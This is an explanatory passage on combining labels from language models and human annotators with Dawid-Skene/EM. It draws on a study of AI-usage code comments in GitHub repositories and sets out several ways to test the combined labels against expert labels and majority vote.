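A small set of human labels can supply starting values for the estimate and test the result. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* had two language models sort 35,278 code comments by the task that AI had helped with and by the kind of help. The models agreed on the task for 67% of the comments and on the kind of help for 57%. Two people had labeled 500 comments and settled their disagreements. The researchers used 400 of these to set the starting class frequencies and confusion matrices for EM, and the other 100 for testing. On the test comments, the models' combined labels matched the human ones with an AC1 of 0.70 for the task and 0.81 for the kind of help. Before discussion, the two people had matched each other with an AC1 of 0.76 for the task and 0.66 for the kind of help.

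These figures are respectable, but with only 100 comments, each has a margin of error of roughly 0.1. The test scored only the combined labels, so it does not show whether combining two models beat using the better one alone.

The models probably missed many bug-fixing comments. Bug fixing made up 6.5% of the usable human-labeled comments but only 1.5% of the full set. The human-labeled comments were a random sample of the same collection, balanced by programming language, and neither chance nor the balancing can explain a fourfold drop. This is a reason for caution about the study's conclusion that developers seldom ask AI for help with bugs.

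Anchoring corrects each model's confusion matrix, but Dawid-Skene still assumes that the models err independently. If each model mislabels 60% of bug fixes as new code, independence implies that both make this error on 36% of bug fixes, while models with shared errors might both make it on nearly 60%. With 400 trusted labels, an organizer can check how often the human label was "new code" when both models' labels were "new code". Rare classes remain a problem, since a class that makes up 3% of the comments has only about 12 examples among the 400.

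### Testing the combined labels

The strongest test of the combined labels is to compare them with expert labels on a random sample of items not used to fit the model. The experts label these items without seeing the combined labels. If 90% of 200 labels match, the margin of error is about four percentage points. Unlike agreement between annotators, this test can expose a bias that the whole crowd shares, provided the experts don't share it. It measures accuracy on rare classes poorly because a random sample contains few examples of them, and on matters of taste the experts' labels are opinions rather than correct answers.

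Comparing the model's labels with majority vote takes almost no extra work, and a large difference can reveal that EM has collapsed into one class or reversed the labels. The comparison doesn't show which method is right, so the experts' time is best spent on items where the two differ. Suppose they differ on 600 of 10,000 items, and experts check 100 of those at random. If the model is right on 65, majority vote on 30 and neither on five, the model's estimated accuracy gain over majority vote is 6% × 0.35, or 2.1 percentage points, across the whole dataset, with a standard error of about half a point. A random sample of 100 from all the items would include only about six on which the methods differ.

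An organizer can also test a method by replacing the answers of a tenth of the annotators with random ones. A working method should rate those annotators near the bottom and change few labels. This catches programming errors and shows how much random spam the method tolerates, but it is a weak test of anything else because real mistakes follow patterns. Replacing three annotators' answers with copies of a fourth's is a harder test. Many methods that pass the first test fail this one because they rate the copies too highly.

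The last test is to train the intended model several times on the combined labels and several times on the majority votes, then compare how well the models perform, which is what most organizers care about. But a model that tolerates noise may do equally well on both sets even if one is more accurate. The test items also need trusted labels, since scoring against the crowd's labels would favor a model that repeats the crowd's biases.
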